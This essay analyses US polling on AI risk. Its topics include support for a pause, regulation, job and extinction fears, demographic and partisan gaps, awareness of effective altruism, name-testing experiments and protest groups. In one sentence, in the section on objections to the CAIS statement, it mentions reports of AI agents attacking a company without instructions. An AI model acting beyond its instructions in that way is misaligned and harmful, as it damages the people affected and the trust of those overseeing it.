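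Support for stopping depends even more on the alternatives a poll offers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, about twice Quinnipiac's 30%. But in the institute's survey nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. Quinnipiac made such people choose, and many of them probably chose to slow down, so support for a pause did not necessarily halve in a year.

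Both results are useful to campaigners, but for different purposes. The 30% prefer a halt to the other options, while the two-thirds figure is closer to the share who would accept one, at least before hearing arguments about its drawbacks.

Most Americans support regulating AI. Quinnipiac found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% of all adults thought it "very" important. It also found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. The condition about slowing development makes the question look tougher than it is, because people who already think AI is moving too fast would see a slowdown as a benefit.

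A harder test would ask respondents to give up something they care about. Fox News came closer to this in December 2025, when it asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still preferred the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. President Trump's main argument against slowing down, that the US must compete with China, therefore rests on a concern that most Americans don't rate very highly.

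*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll by its publisher, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. The poll made voters choose between policies for advanced AI, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This format avoids agreement bias, but the institute chose the alternatives, and an opponent of regulation would have written stronger ones.

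Few respondents who favored regulation can have had a particular standard in mind. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August survey in which people's actual knowledge of AI did not match how much they thought they knew. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation. Ipsos asked only about the amount of regulation, and two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little, while 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. Politicians can take these answers as public support for acting, but they can learn much less from them about whether the public would prefer licensing, audits or liability, or what it would give up to get them.

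### Extinction and jobs

About twice as many Americans see a high risk of mass job losses as see a high risk of extinction. Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth, and these are the shares who rated each a high risk:

- AI hacking into secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
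- human extinction: 33%

Only 13% of respondents saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs, and 52% saw little or no chance.

Americans worry more about AI's effect on the job market than on their own jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports figures from Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% the year before, and 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

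People can think an outcome less likely without thinking it less important. When AP-NORC asked what the government should make a priority, roughly 8 in 10 people rated protecting workers as important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. But they rated each aim separately and could call all of them very important. Human control is also a broad aim, which can appeal both to people who dislike automated job interviews and to people who fear a takeover. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, put job losses first, including his own, and imagined driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

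The best way to measure which issues concern people would be to ask them to name the country's problems in their own words, before anyone mentioned AI. Of the polls here, Jain's comes closest, because voters picked their top two issues from across politics. Only 6% included AI. In total, 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Jain reported that 25% of all voters thought it likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did.

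About two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI in early June did not think it was likely to end humanity. Jain's figures don't show what concerned them instead, though jobs and data centres are obvious candidates. The movement's natural base was the people who believed in the danger and put it near the top of their list. They were then around one voter in fifty, though the share may be larger now, given what Shor reported in September.

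Americans are more suspicious of some uses of AI than others. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about AI in science and technology, and 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make life worse. CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances. But 70% in the Wisconsin survey expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 59% thought AI in science would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Many people evidently expect AI both to help with research and to do damage in the process, which is close to what AI safety researchers believe.

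### Women and men

Women are more sceptical of AI than men, and the gap is too large to be chance. The 10-point gap on the pace of AI comes from a survey of 5,119 people with an overall margin of error of 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). If about half of them were women, the margin of error on a gap between the sexes is around 3 points. The same survey found that 33% of women and 27% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally over the next 20 years, a smaller difference that is probably also real.

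One common explanation is that women have less experience with AI, but Pew's evidence only partly supports this. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that men and women are now equally likely to use chatbots, so the gap can't be a matter of who has tried one. Men do use them more often, and frequent use might make people more comfortable with AI. People who already like AI might also use it more. Pew surveyed everyone at a single time, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

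Rutgers University found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, so frequent use does not eliminate worry. To test whether differences in use explain the gap between men and women, a researcher would compare men and women who use AI equally often for similar tasks and see how much of the gap remained. Following the same people over time would be a better test.

The gaps between women and men are in their views of AI's pace and of personal harm. These gaps don't establish that women are more afraid of extinction, because a woman who expects AI to harm her may be thinking about her pay.

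### Young adults

Adults under 30 are the age group most hostile to AI, even though they tend to be the most familiar with it. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of them called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. Ipsos put some questions to only half its sample. If this was one of them, only about 220 people under 30 answered it, but the margin of error on the 12-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups would still be around 7 points.

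Young people's opinion of AI is also getting worse. McClain and Park found that concern among young adults kept rising while the national figure barely moved. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes became less favorable most sharply in the same group, whose trust in how businesses use AI also fell more than that of older adults.

Pollsters most often point to work as the explanation. McClain and Park reported that worry about job losses is also rising, and in Quinnipiac's March poll Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation. It makes sense that people at the start of their careers would mind most, since they have more working years in which AI could affect them. YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to have a major impact on their lives.

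There is some evidence at the level of individuals. In a poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, three-quarters of those very worried about job losses were pessimistic about AI's future impact, compared with about a third of those not worried at all. These figures cover Americans of all ages, though, and the link could run the other way, since someone who thinks badly of AI in general will readily believe that it destroys jobs.

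A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May found instead that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS suggested that this was because younger people know AI better. But if familiarity were reassuring in general, young people should also be the most positive about AI, and on most measures they are the least positive. The survey also used an opt-in panel, and such panels are weakest with respondents under 30, so the Pew and Quinnipiac findings seem more trustworthy on this point.

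Concern for the environment may also help explain young adults' hostility to AI. Research!America found that 18- to 24-year-olds were more likely than others to call AI a risk, and suggested a connection with their greater concern about climate change. Ipsos found that 80% of adults under 30 opposed a new data centre in their community, compared with 69% of those 65 or older. Neither survey shows that concern for the climate causes dislike of AI, since young and old people differ in many other ways. But if it does, part of young adults' hostility is about electricity and water, and a campaign about superintelligence might not address it.

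### Income, education, race and religion

Better-off Americans think more highly of AI. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of it, compared with 43% of all voters. Fox didn't test any explanations for this, but richer people may be more likely to own shares that have risen with AI, or to have jobs in which AI helps them rather than competes with them.

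Richer Americans like AI but also see its dangers. Ipsos found that majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and similar majorities saw a high risk that it would worsen inequality. The rich and the poor seem to disagree mainly about whether AI is worth having despite the harm.

Education is hard to separate from income and sex in the published figures. Fox listed women without a college degree among the more pessimistic groups, with 60% unfavourable against 54% of voters overall. These women differ from the average voter in sex, education and, usually, income, and any of these could explain the 6-point gap. A pollster with the full data could separate them by running a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant.

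Good figures by race are even rarer. The CBS News (2026) tables for its May survey break down one item on the motives of AI companies by race, and 73% of white respondents and 70% of both Black and Hispanic respondents answered yes. The weighted count of Black respondents was 254, so the margin of error on the gap between Black and white Americans is at least 6 points. There may be no difference, or a moderate one that a survey of this size would miss. A question about companies' motives is also a poor substitute for one about catastrophe.

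Fox found that 52% of Catholics had a favourable view of AI, 9 points above the average. Catholics are about a fifth of Americans, so a typical poll of 1,000 voters would include about 200 of them, with a margin of error of around 7 points for that group. Even if the gap is real, it could reflect Catholics' age, income or party rather than their faith, so it is weak evidence for any theory about faith and AI.

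### Why some people rejected the CAIS statement

Very few pollsters ask people why they are not persuaded. Rethink Priorities did in 2023, after a survey in which 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It recruited a new sample of 1,101 people from Prolific, an opt-in pool, and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second checked the sorting. A comment could fall under several themes.

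Other priorities were the most common objection, at 36%. Many of these people objected to the comparison in the sentence more than to the idea that AI is a risk, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". They might have supported action on AI if the sentence hadn't ranked it beside nuclear war. Others brought up problems that the sentence doesn't mention, especially climate change.

Flat denial that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) was slightly more common than the view that AI was not a threat yet (21.6%). One person found it hard to worry about a technology that couldn't take dictation reliably. Another 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control, often because people program it, and only 2.9% dismissed extinction by AI as science fiction.

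In the sample, 43.3% of younger people said that other problems came first, compared with 27.8% of older people. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Rethink Priorities had compared many groups and themes without predicting this result, and such searches tend to turn up a few striking differences by luck. Rethink Priorities called for a larger study to confirm the finding. If it holds, it would help explain how young adults can be the group most hostile to AI without being the most receptive to warnings of extinction.

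The study has other limits. The sample was unweighted, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. People don't always know why they believe something, and may give a respectable reason when asked on a form.

Several of the reasons are less convincing now than they were in 2023. Reports since then of agents attacking a company without instructions are evidence against the beliefs that AI can only do as programmed and that it is decades from being dangerous. Someone who read those reports could still believe that other problems matter more, since that also depends on how serious the other problems are.

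The study seems to have no full successor, but two later polls cover some of the same topics. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%, so the rival fears people had mentioned in 2023 were still common. But the question was about likelihood, and someone who thinks nuclear war is the more likely cause could still want the government to spend its next dollar on AI.

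Jain's poll bears more directly on priorities. Of the voters who thought extinction from AI likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two issues. The typical objector in 2023 also put other problems first, but doubted the risk or thought it exaggerated. Perhaps the voters in Jain's poll expect extinction to come after their lifetimes, see nothing a politician could do about it, or have more immediate worries, such as rent. A pollster could find out by asking them, as Rethink Priorities asked the objectors.

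## What people think of the movement and its names

People who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement were judging a claim about AI, and few of them probably knew much about the organisation that wrote it. Most Americans may have no opinion of the AI safety movement, because they have barely noticed it. The best evidence comes from Pulse, a recurring Rethink Priorities survey of US adults about effective altruism (EA), AI and charitable causes. The first wave ran from July to September 2024. The second ran from February to April 2025, with about 5,600 people.

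Because Pulse uses opt-in panels, the researchers had to check responses for inattention, bots, fraud and ticking of fake items. Of the 8,034 people who began the first wave, 4,890 remained after these checks, according to the full report, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. The researchers then adjusted the results to represent all US adults, as they had for their poll on the center's statement. Open Philanthropy, which has links to EA, paid for the first wave. Since the main finding was that hardly anyone had heard of EA, the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

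### Who has heard of effective altruism

In the second wave, Rethink Priorities estimated that 12% of US adults would claim to have heard of EA, but that only 1 to 2% really had. To get the lower figure, it showed people a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. Those who ticked "effective altruism" were then asked whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said they did were asked to explain it briefly in their own words. In the first wave, a trained coder and a Claude model each rated the explanations by the same criteria, and the team reviewed any disagreements.

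Fewer than 1% of adults gave an explanation that met the stricter of two standards. To meet it, an explanation had to clearly mention a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or a person associated with the movement. A vaguer allusion was enough for the looser standard. Definitions copied from the web counted for neither.

The list also included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities made up, and 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of it. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, might likewise tick "effective altruism" because she knows both words and together they sound like something that exists. Fewer respondents, 5%, said they had heard of "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. YouGov once reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, but most of them had probably also just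 recognised the words.

The written check can also miss people, since someone who knows EA well but types a careless three-word answer counts as unaware. But a great many people would have to do that to account for the gap between 2% and 12%. The stricter standard is also lenient enough that it would count someone who knew only that EA had something to do with Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA supporter whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal.

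Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA. Awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. *Pulse 2024* mentions separate work at elite American universities, where awareness may average over 10%. Many future journalists, officials and AI researchers study at these universities, so EA's reputation there probably matters more than the national figure suggests.

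Only 1 to 2% of the 5,600 people surveyed, or about 55 to 110 people, knew of EA. Of these, 65 to 70% viewed it positively and 20 to 28% negatively, with a margin of error of around 10 points. People who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. In the first wave, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining EA. All nine disliked EA, and they made up more than half of those who did. The scandal may have put them off EA, or people who already disliked EA may have been more likely to mention the scandal.

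The movement's thinkers are almost unknown. About 20% of adults had heard of Bankman-Fried and 18% of Sam Altman, but only 1 to 2% claimed to know Will MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, two philosophers whose books shaped EA and the debate about AI risk. The same share claimed to know an invented person.

Rethink Priorities also showed a short description of EA to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57% reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. The description was about using evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and it listed AI last among the causes. That gave people little to dislike, and a critic's description would have been received less well. Even so, the positive share fell between the two waves, from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. Both declines came more than a year before the White House attacked EA by name.

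### AI risk among other causes

Americans rate AI risk as important, but less so than most other causes. In the second wave, Rethink Priorities asked 2,773 people to give ten causes a score out of 10 for importance, and asked another 2,835 to rate their support for donations to the same causes from −3 to +3. Cancer research came top for importance with 8.9, followed by mental health with 8.6. Climate change and farmed animal welfare came last with 7.4. AI risk was in the bottom half, so it scored between 7.4 and 8.3. It ranked lower for donations, where it tied for last with nuclear weapons at 1.1.

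All ten causes scored well, partly because people rated each one separately. The donation question is an imperfect measure of support for AI safety, because someone can think the danger is serious and still expect governments or AI companies to pay for dealing with it. Nuclear weapons ranked fourth for importance but scored poorly on donations. Rethink Priorities suspected this was because people don't know of any charity that could help, and the same could be true of AI.

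AI risk divided the parties less than several better-liked causes did. Jacomassi, in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, listed it with cancer research and mental health among the causes that drew fairly even support from both parties. Climate change, by contrast, scored 8.7 among Democrats and 5.8 among Republicans in the first wave.

In another part of the survey, Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 people how much they agreed with statements of the main positions in the argument about AI, on a scale from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). Each person saw the statements about danger and acceleration and one of the two about ethics.

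| Position in the statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI raises ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy | 1.4 |
| AI could pose a significant danger to humanity | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems deserve more attention than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should speed up to gain the benefits | −0.3 |

The danger statement also called for action, which could include research, regulation or even a pause, so people who agree with it don't necessarily support slowing down.

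Researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction have often accused each other of distracting the public. The public doesn't seem to see a conflict. Agreement with the ethics statement fell by 0.4 points when the wording put ethics at the expense of speculative harms. In the first wave, people who agreed that ethics should come first were also more likely to agree that AI was dangerous (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some people tend to agree with any statement, which would push the correlation up. But they would have agreed with acceleration too, and people who agreed with acceleration were less likely to agree that AI was dangerous (−0.34).

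It was easy for these respondents to agree. In the second wave, 37% of adults said they worried about AI "only a little bit" in daily life, and 19% said not at all.

In early 2025, 18- to 24-year-olds were one of only two demographic groups in Pulse that leaned slightly towards acceleration, and people over 65 were the most opposed to it. This fits badly with the 2026 polls, in which adults under 30 were the age group most hostile to AI. Young people may have changed their minds, since Gallup found that attitudes to AI worsened most in that age group. But opt-in panels are least reliable for young people, so the Pulse figure may have been wrong.

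### Testing the names

Rethink Priorities had already tested how much a cause's name affects how much people like it, in three pilot experiments published in 2024. All three used a 7-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

In the first study, about 1,400 US adults saw either a milder or a more provocative description of each of several causes. For AI, the milder description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the provocative one mentioned extinction. Provocative descriptions generally did worse. The choice of description made a large difference for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but none for climate change or pandemics.

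The second experiment randomly assigned about 2,100 US adults to see only the names, only the descriptions, or both. All three groups liked longtermism least. People also chose it least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite. A better name would therefore not have solved the problem, since people disliked the idea even without seeing its name. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a name, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". People who saw only the names tended to be neutral about most of the others, probably because they couldn't tell what those names meant.

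The third experiment, with about 1,200 UK adults, compared AI safety directly with EA and longtermism. For each pair, the researchers reported a probability of superiority, which is roughly the chance that a person would rate one item above the other. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Item | Average rating out of 7 | Chance that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
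| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness did about as well as AI safety. EA and climate change action were in the tier below, close to effective giving. A preference for concrete causes over abstract movements wouldn't explain all the results. Climate change action is concrete but did no better than EA, and global catastrophic risk reduction tied with AI safety despite being a very abstract phrase. Perhaps people like the idea of protection from disaster, and climate change has become too political to benefit from that appeal.

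Forecasters did not predict this. People betting on Manifold, a prediction market site, put the chance that "effective giving" would beat "AI safety" in the UK at 72%, and four of their six predictions about the experiments were wrong. Campaigners who choose a name by instinct may be no better at predicting how people will respond to it.

How much people like a phrase is a poor guide to what they will do. The UK respondents liked pandemic preparedness, but it did relatively badly when they chose a topic to learn more about, while AI safety did well on both measures. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone would join a group, give money or change their vote. Each person in the UK study also rated all the items, so they may have judged them against each other. To find out how many more people "AI safety" would attract than "effective altruism", the researchers would have needed to show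 each person only one of the two names.

The phrase "AI safety" may also be popular because it is hard to oppose. A parent may take it to mean a chatbot that won't harm children, while the movement often means preventing an AI takeover. Its high rating is therefore evidence that the phrase won't put people off, but very little evidence that they agree with campaigners.

### After the autumn of 2026

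The publicity of September 2026 gave EA more attention than it had ever had, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Pulse check since. Repeating the written check would measure any change in awareness better than asking people whether they have heard of EA, because 8% say yes to a term that doesn't exist. With 5,600 people, the simple margin of error on a share of 1.5% is about 0.3 points, so a new wave would almost certainly detect a doubling to 3%.

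The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped launch the movement, answered the Pentagon's slogan in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* by citing The Economist's claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. That would fit the Pulse figures. But Singer compared this support with President Trump's approval rating, which is misleading because nearly every American has a view of Trump, while probably only a small group knows EA's tenets. In early 2025, that group was disproportionately educated and male.

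Some editors still assumed that their readers needed an introduction to effective altruism. In late November the French magazine Le Grand Continent ran a long explainer, *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), which presented it as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

"Doomer" has become an ordinary word in headlines. A week after Jacob Coxon resigned, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, described "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) appeared the same day, and its headline is so similar that both may come from one agency text. Pairing "doomer" with "booster" is probably less insulting than using "doomer" alone. It also puts people who want independent safety tests at one extreme of the debate, although most Americans want companies to meet independent standards.

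In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) offered to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom. If others adopt this distinction, the term "AI safety" could keep its good reputation but lose its association with the belief in catastrophe that many of the field's researchers started from. Pollsters don't appear to have asked the public what either term means, so it's impossible to tell whether the meaning has already shifted.

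### The dispute over insularity

The few people who know the movement often find it insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from the spring of 2026, describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID". Most passers-by would have needed someone to explain the allusion to the OpenAI board's reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023.

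The movement originally chose to seek influence through insiders rather than the public. Its early members feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since Bostrom's bestselling 2014 book on the danger partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Some insiders came to regret the secrecy. Asked about the community's mistakes in a survey around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly of overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said that outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives when they lead to the same behaviour as deliberately seeking power.

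We can learn what insiders regret from seventeen experts, but not what the public thinks. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, said the usual reaction outside Washington and Silicon Valley is "Who are you guys?" That reaction is much closer to the Pulse results than the experts' regrets are.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the movement needs ordinary supporters because Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and organised voters will decide what goes into the law. He thinks the people who fight hardest are those AI already affects, such as graduates who can't find work. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads", starting with parents and people who live near data centres. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly argues that campaigning directly on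 existential risk may not be a viable way to mobilise the public. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks a movement that takes up everyone's worries will end up dropping existential risk, the worry it exists to address. Demands that draw large crowds to protests, such as a ban on new data centres, are not necessarily good policy either. He thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and fears a clumsy popular campaign could destroy both.

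The Pulse surveys partly support McCoy, because people who worry about present harms already tend to agree that AI is dangerous, so a coalition wouldn't need to convince them. But Leicht's objection is about what politicians give up in negotiations, which attitude surveys don't measure. Senator Bernie Sanders is an early test case. He met two of the best-known writers on extinction risk in February 2026, and in September he promised a bill that would ban superintelligence as well as pause AI development. So a populist took up the movement's most drastic demand and kept it, although the promised bill has not yet been negotiated.

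Potential allies may also not want an alliance. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) described asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why extinction activists and data-centre protesters had so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the AI apocalypse a science-fiction story that helps AI companies sell their products, so his audience was probably unusually sceptical. But McCoy and Sherman hope to recruit people like them.

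### Protest groups

Protests about AI are still small. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies on 28 February 2026, and called the march the largest protest ever specifically about AI. PauseAI demanded that chief executives publicly support a pause. Stop AI is blunter, with posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

No published survey seems to measure what the public thinks of either group, so the best evidence on whether radicals help or hurt a cause comes from environmental protest. A more extreme group that works alongside moderate ones, which researchers call a radical flank, could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

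Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises two experiments. In the first, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, 455 Americans read an invented newspaper article about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. They were randomly assigned to read about nonviolent protest, violent protest, or a moderate main group with a radical flank. This time, the radical flank lowered support for the radicals themselves. Neither result suggests that radicals damage support for the moderates, but the second experiment did not clearly repeat the benefit to the moderates found in the first.

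Surveys about real protests suggest the same thing. After Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, protested on the M25 motorway around London, the share of UK adults who said they supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, so other news could have caused the rise, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Earlier, Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each before, during and after most of a wave of disruptive climate protests, and found no loss of support for climate policy. If each survey drew a new sample, the margin of error on a change between two of them would be about 3 percentage points, so the surveys rule out a large backlash but could have missed a small one.

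These findings may not carry over to AI. More than nine in ten UK adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth already had its own reputation. Moderate groups can benefit from the contrast with radical ones only if people can tell them apart. Few Americans could name an AI safety group, so a shocking act by one supporter might affect their view of all the groups.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Transformer, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many commenters on Reddit and Instagram applauded the attack, and some asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. These commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but their anger seems to have been more about billionaires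 than extinction.

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center said publicly that such statements did not reflect its values, which is how a moderate group would try to distance itself from a radical flank.

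## Republicans, Democrats and the 2026 midterm elections

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 31% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) extended the comparison to 2025, and Roser quoted the figures for June 2026. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

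| Pew survey | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | Republicans +15 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans +13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats +1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats +7 |

Both parties grew more worried between 2021 and 2023. Since then they have each moved 10 points in opposite directions, so the national figure has hardly changed.

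Part of the reason is probably who holds the White House. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The figures for the European Union were almost exactly reversed, so Democrats trusted the EU more than their own government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) also found that Democrats had become the more doubtful party on whether the government can regulate AI. Few people know much about American or European AI rules, and many respondents were presumably judging the politicians in charge. This is awkward for AI safety, because most of its demands require government action, and the party whose voters are keener on a slowdown has less faith in the current government.

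The two parties also now differ in their opinions of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that they had viewed the companies about equally in 2024 and very differently two years later, according to the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. These answers are hard to reconcile with Pew's figures, in which Republicans' views barely changed over the year and Democrats became more worried. People are bad at remembering what they used to think, so Pew's method of repeating the same question measures change better.

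### Why one gap is three times the other

By September the parties looked much further apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, compared with 7 in Pew's June survey.

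The fact that "very serious" is a stronger answer does not by itself explain the wider gap between the parties. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, with the same spread but with the Democratic curve a little further towards worry. On Pew's question, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans fall beyond a line near the middle. If the line moved until only 53% of Democrats were beyond it, about 46% of Republicans would still be beyond it, and the gap would remain 7 points. For the Republican share to fall to 29%, the curves would have to be about three and a half times as far apart.

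It seems likely that the Pew and YouGov questions measured different things and that opinion also changed over the summer. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in daily life, so a Republican who dislikes chatbots in classrooms can give the same answer as a Democrat who dislikes data centres. YouGov asked about AI's risks a few days after the president had dismissed the greatest of them, when calling the risks very serious was partly a way of taking sides.

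How each pollster defines a party supporter matters less. YouGov lists independents separately, while Pew assigns most of them to the party they lean toward, and these leaners tend to have milder views. But if a quarter of each party's supporters in YouGov's poll were leaners who answered like the average independent, the gap between the parties would still be 18 points.

Polls about the pace of AI suggest that the parties did move further apart. In July, before the alarm of September, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll at the end of September, the figures were 76% and 54%, as Labow reported. The gap grew from 12 points to 22, mostly because the Democratic figure was higher. The two pollsters use different panels, and about a tenth of YouGov's respondents gave no view, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

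### What Trump said

Trump first responded to the September warnings by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He said this on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay. He also argued that the country had to beat China in the AI race, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). That month he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, as EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reported.

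He then began trying to take charge of AI. By early October he had held a summit with technology executives, argued that their companies should "self-regulate", and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

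Trump's tone changed much more than his policy. He went from dismissing the danger to saying it could be managed, a real concession to the people who had warned about it. But the condition about China would let him reject almost any particular guardrail, and he could have made his 19 November statement in September.

### Whether Republican voters followed him

The poll taken closest to the "hoax" remark, *Trump and AI* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Its single page of results names neither a client nor a polling firm, so its sponsor is unknown. The format closely matches that of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), and both groups want tighter rules. But *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, has the same format, which suggests a shared pollster but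 doesn't reveal who paid for the poll. It is safest to read the results as if an advocate of regulation had commissioned them.

With that caution, 40% of Republicans in the poll approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. On his job as a whole, 77% approved. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation, although more of them thought Trump prioritised innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Respondents could choose safety without giving anything up, so the 73% is weak evidence of what Republicans would sacrifice for it. The large share who were unsure about Trump's policy is more informative, and harder for a sponsor to produce with slanted wording. It also limits how far he can lead his voters on AI.

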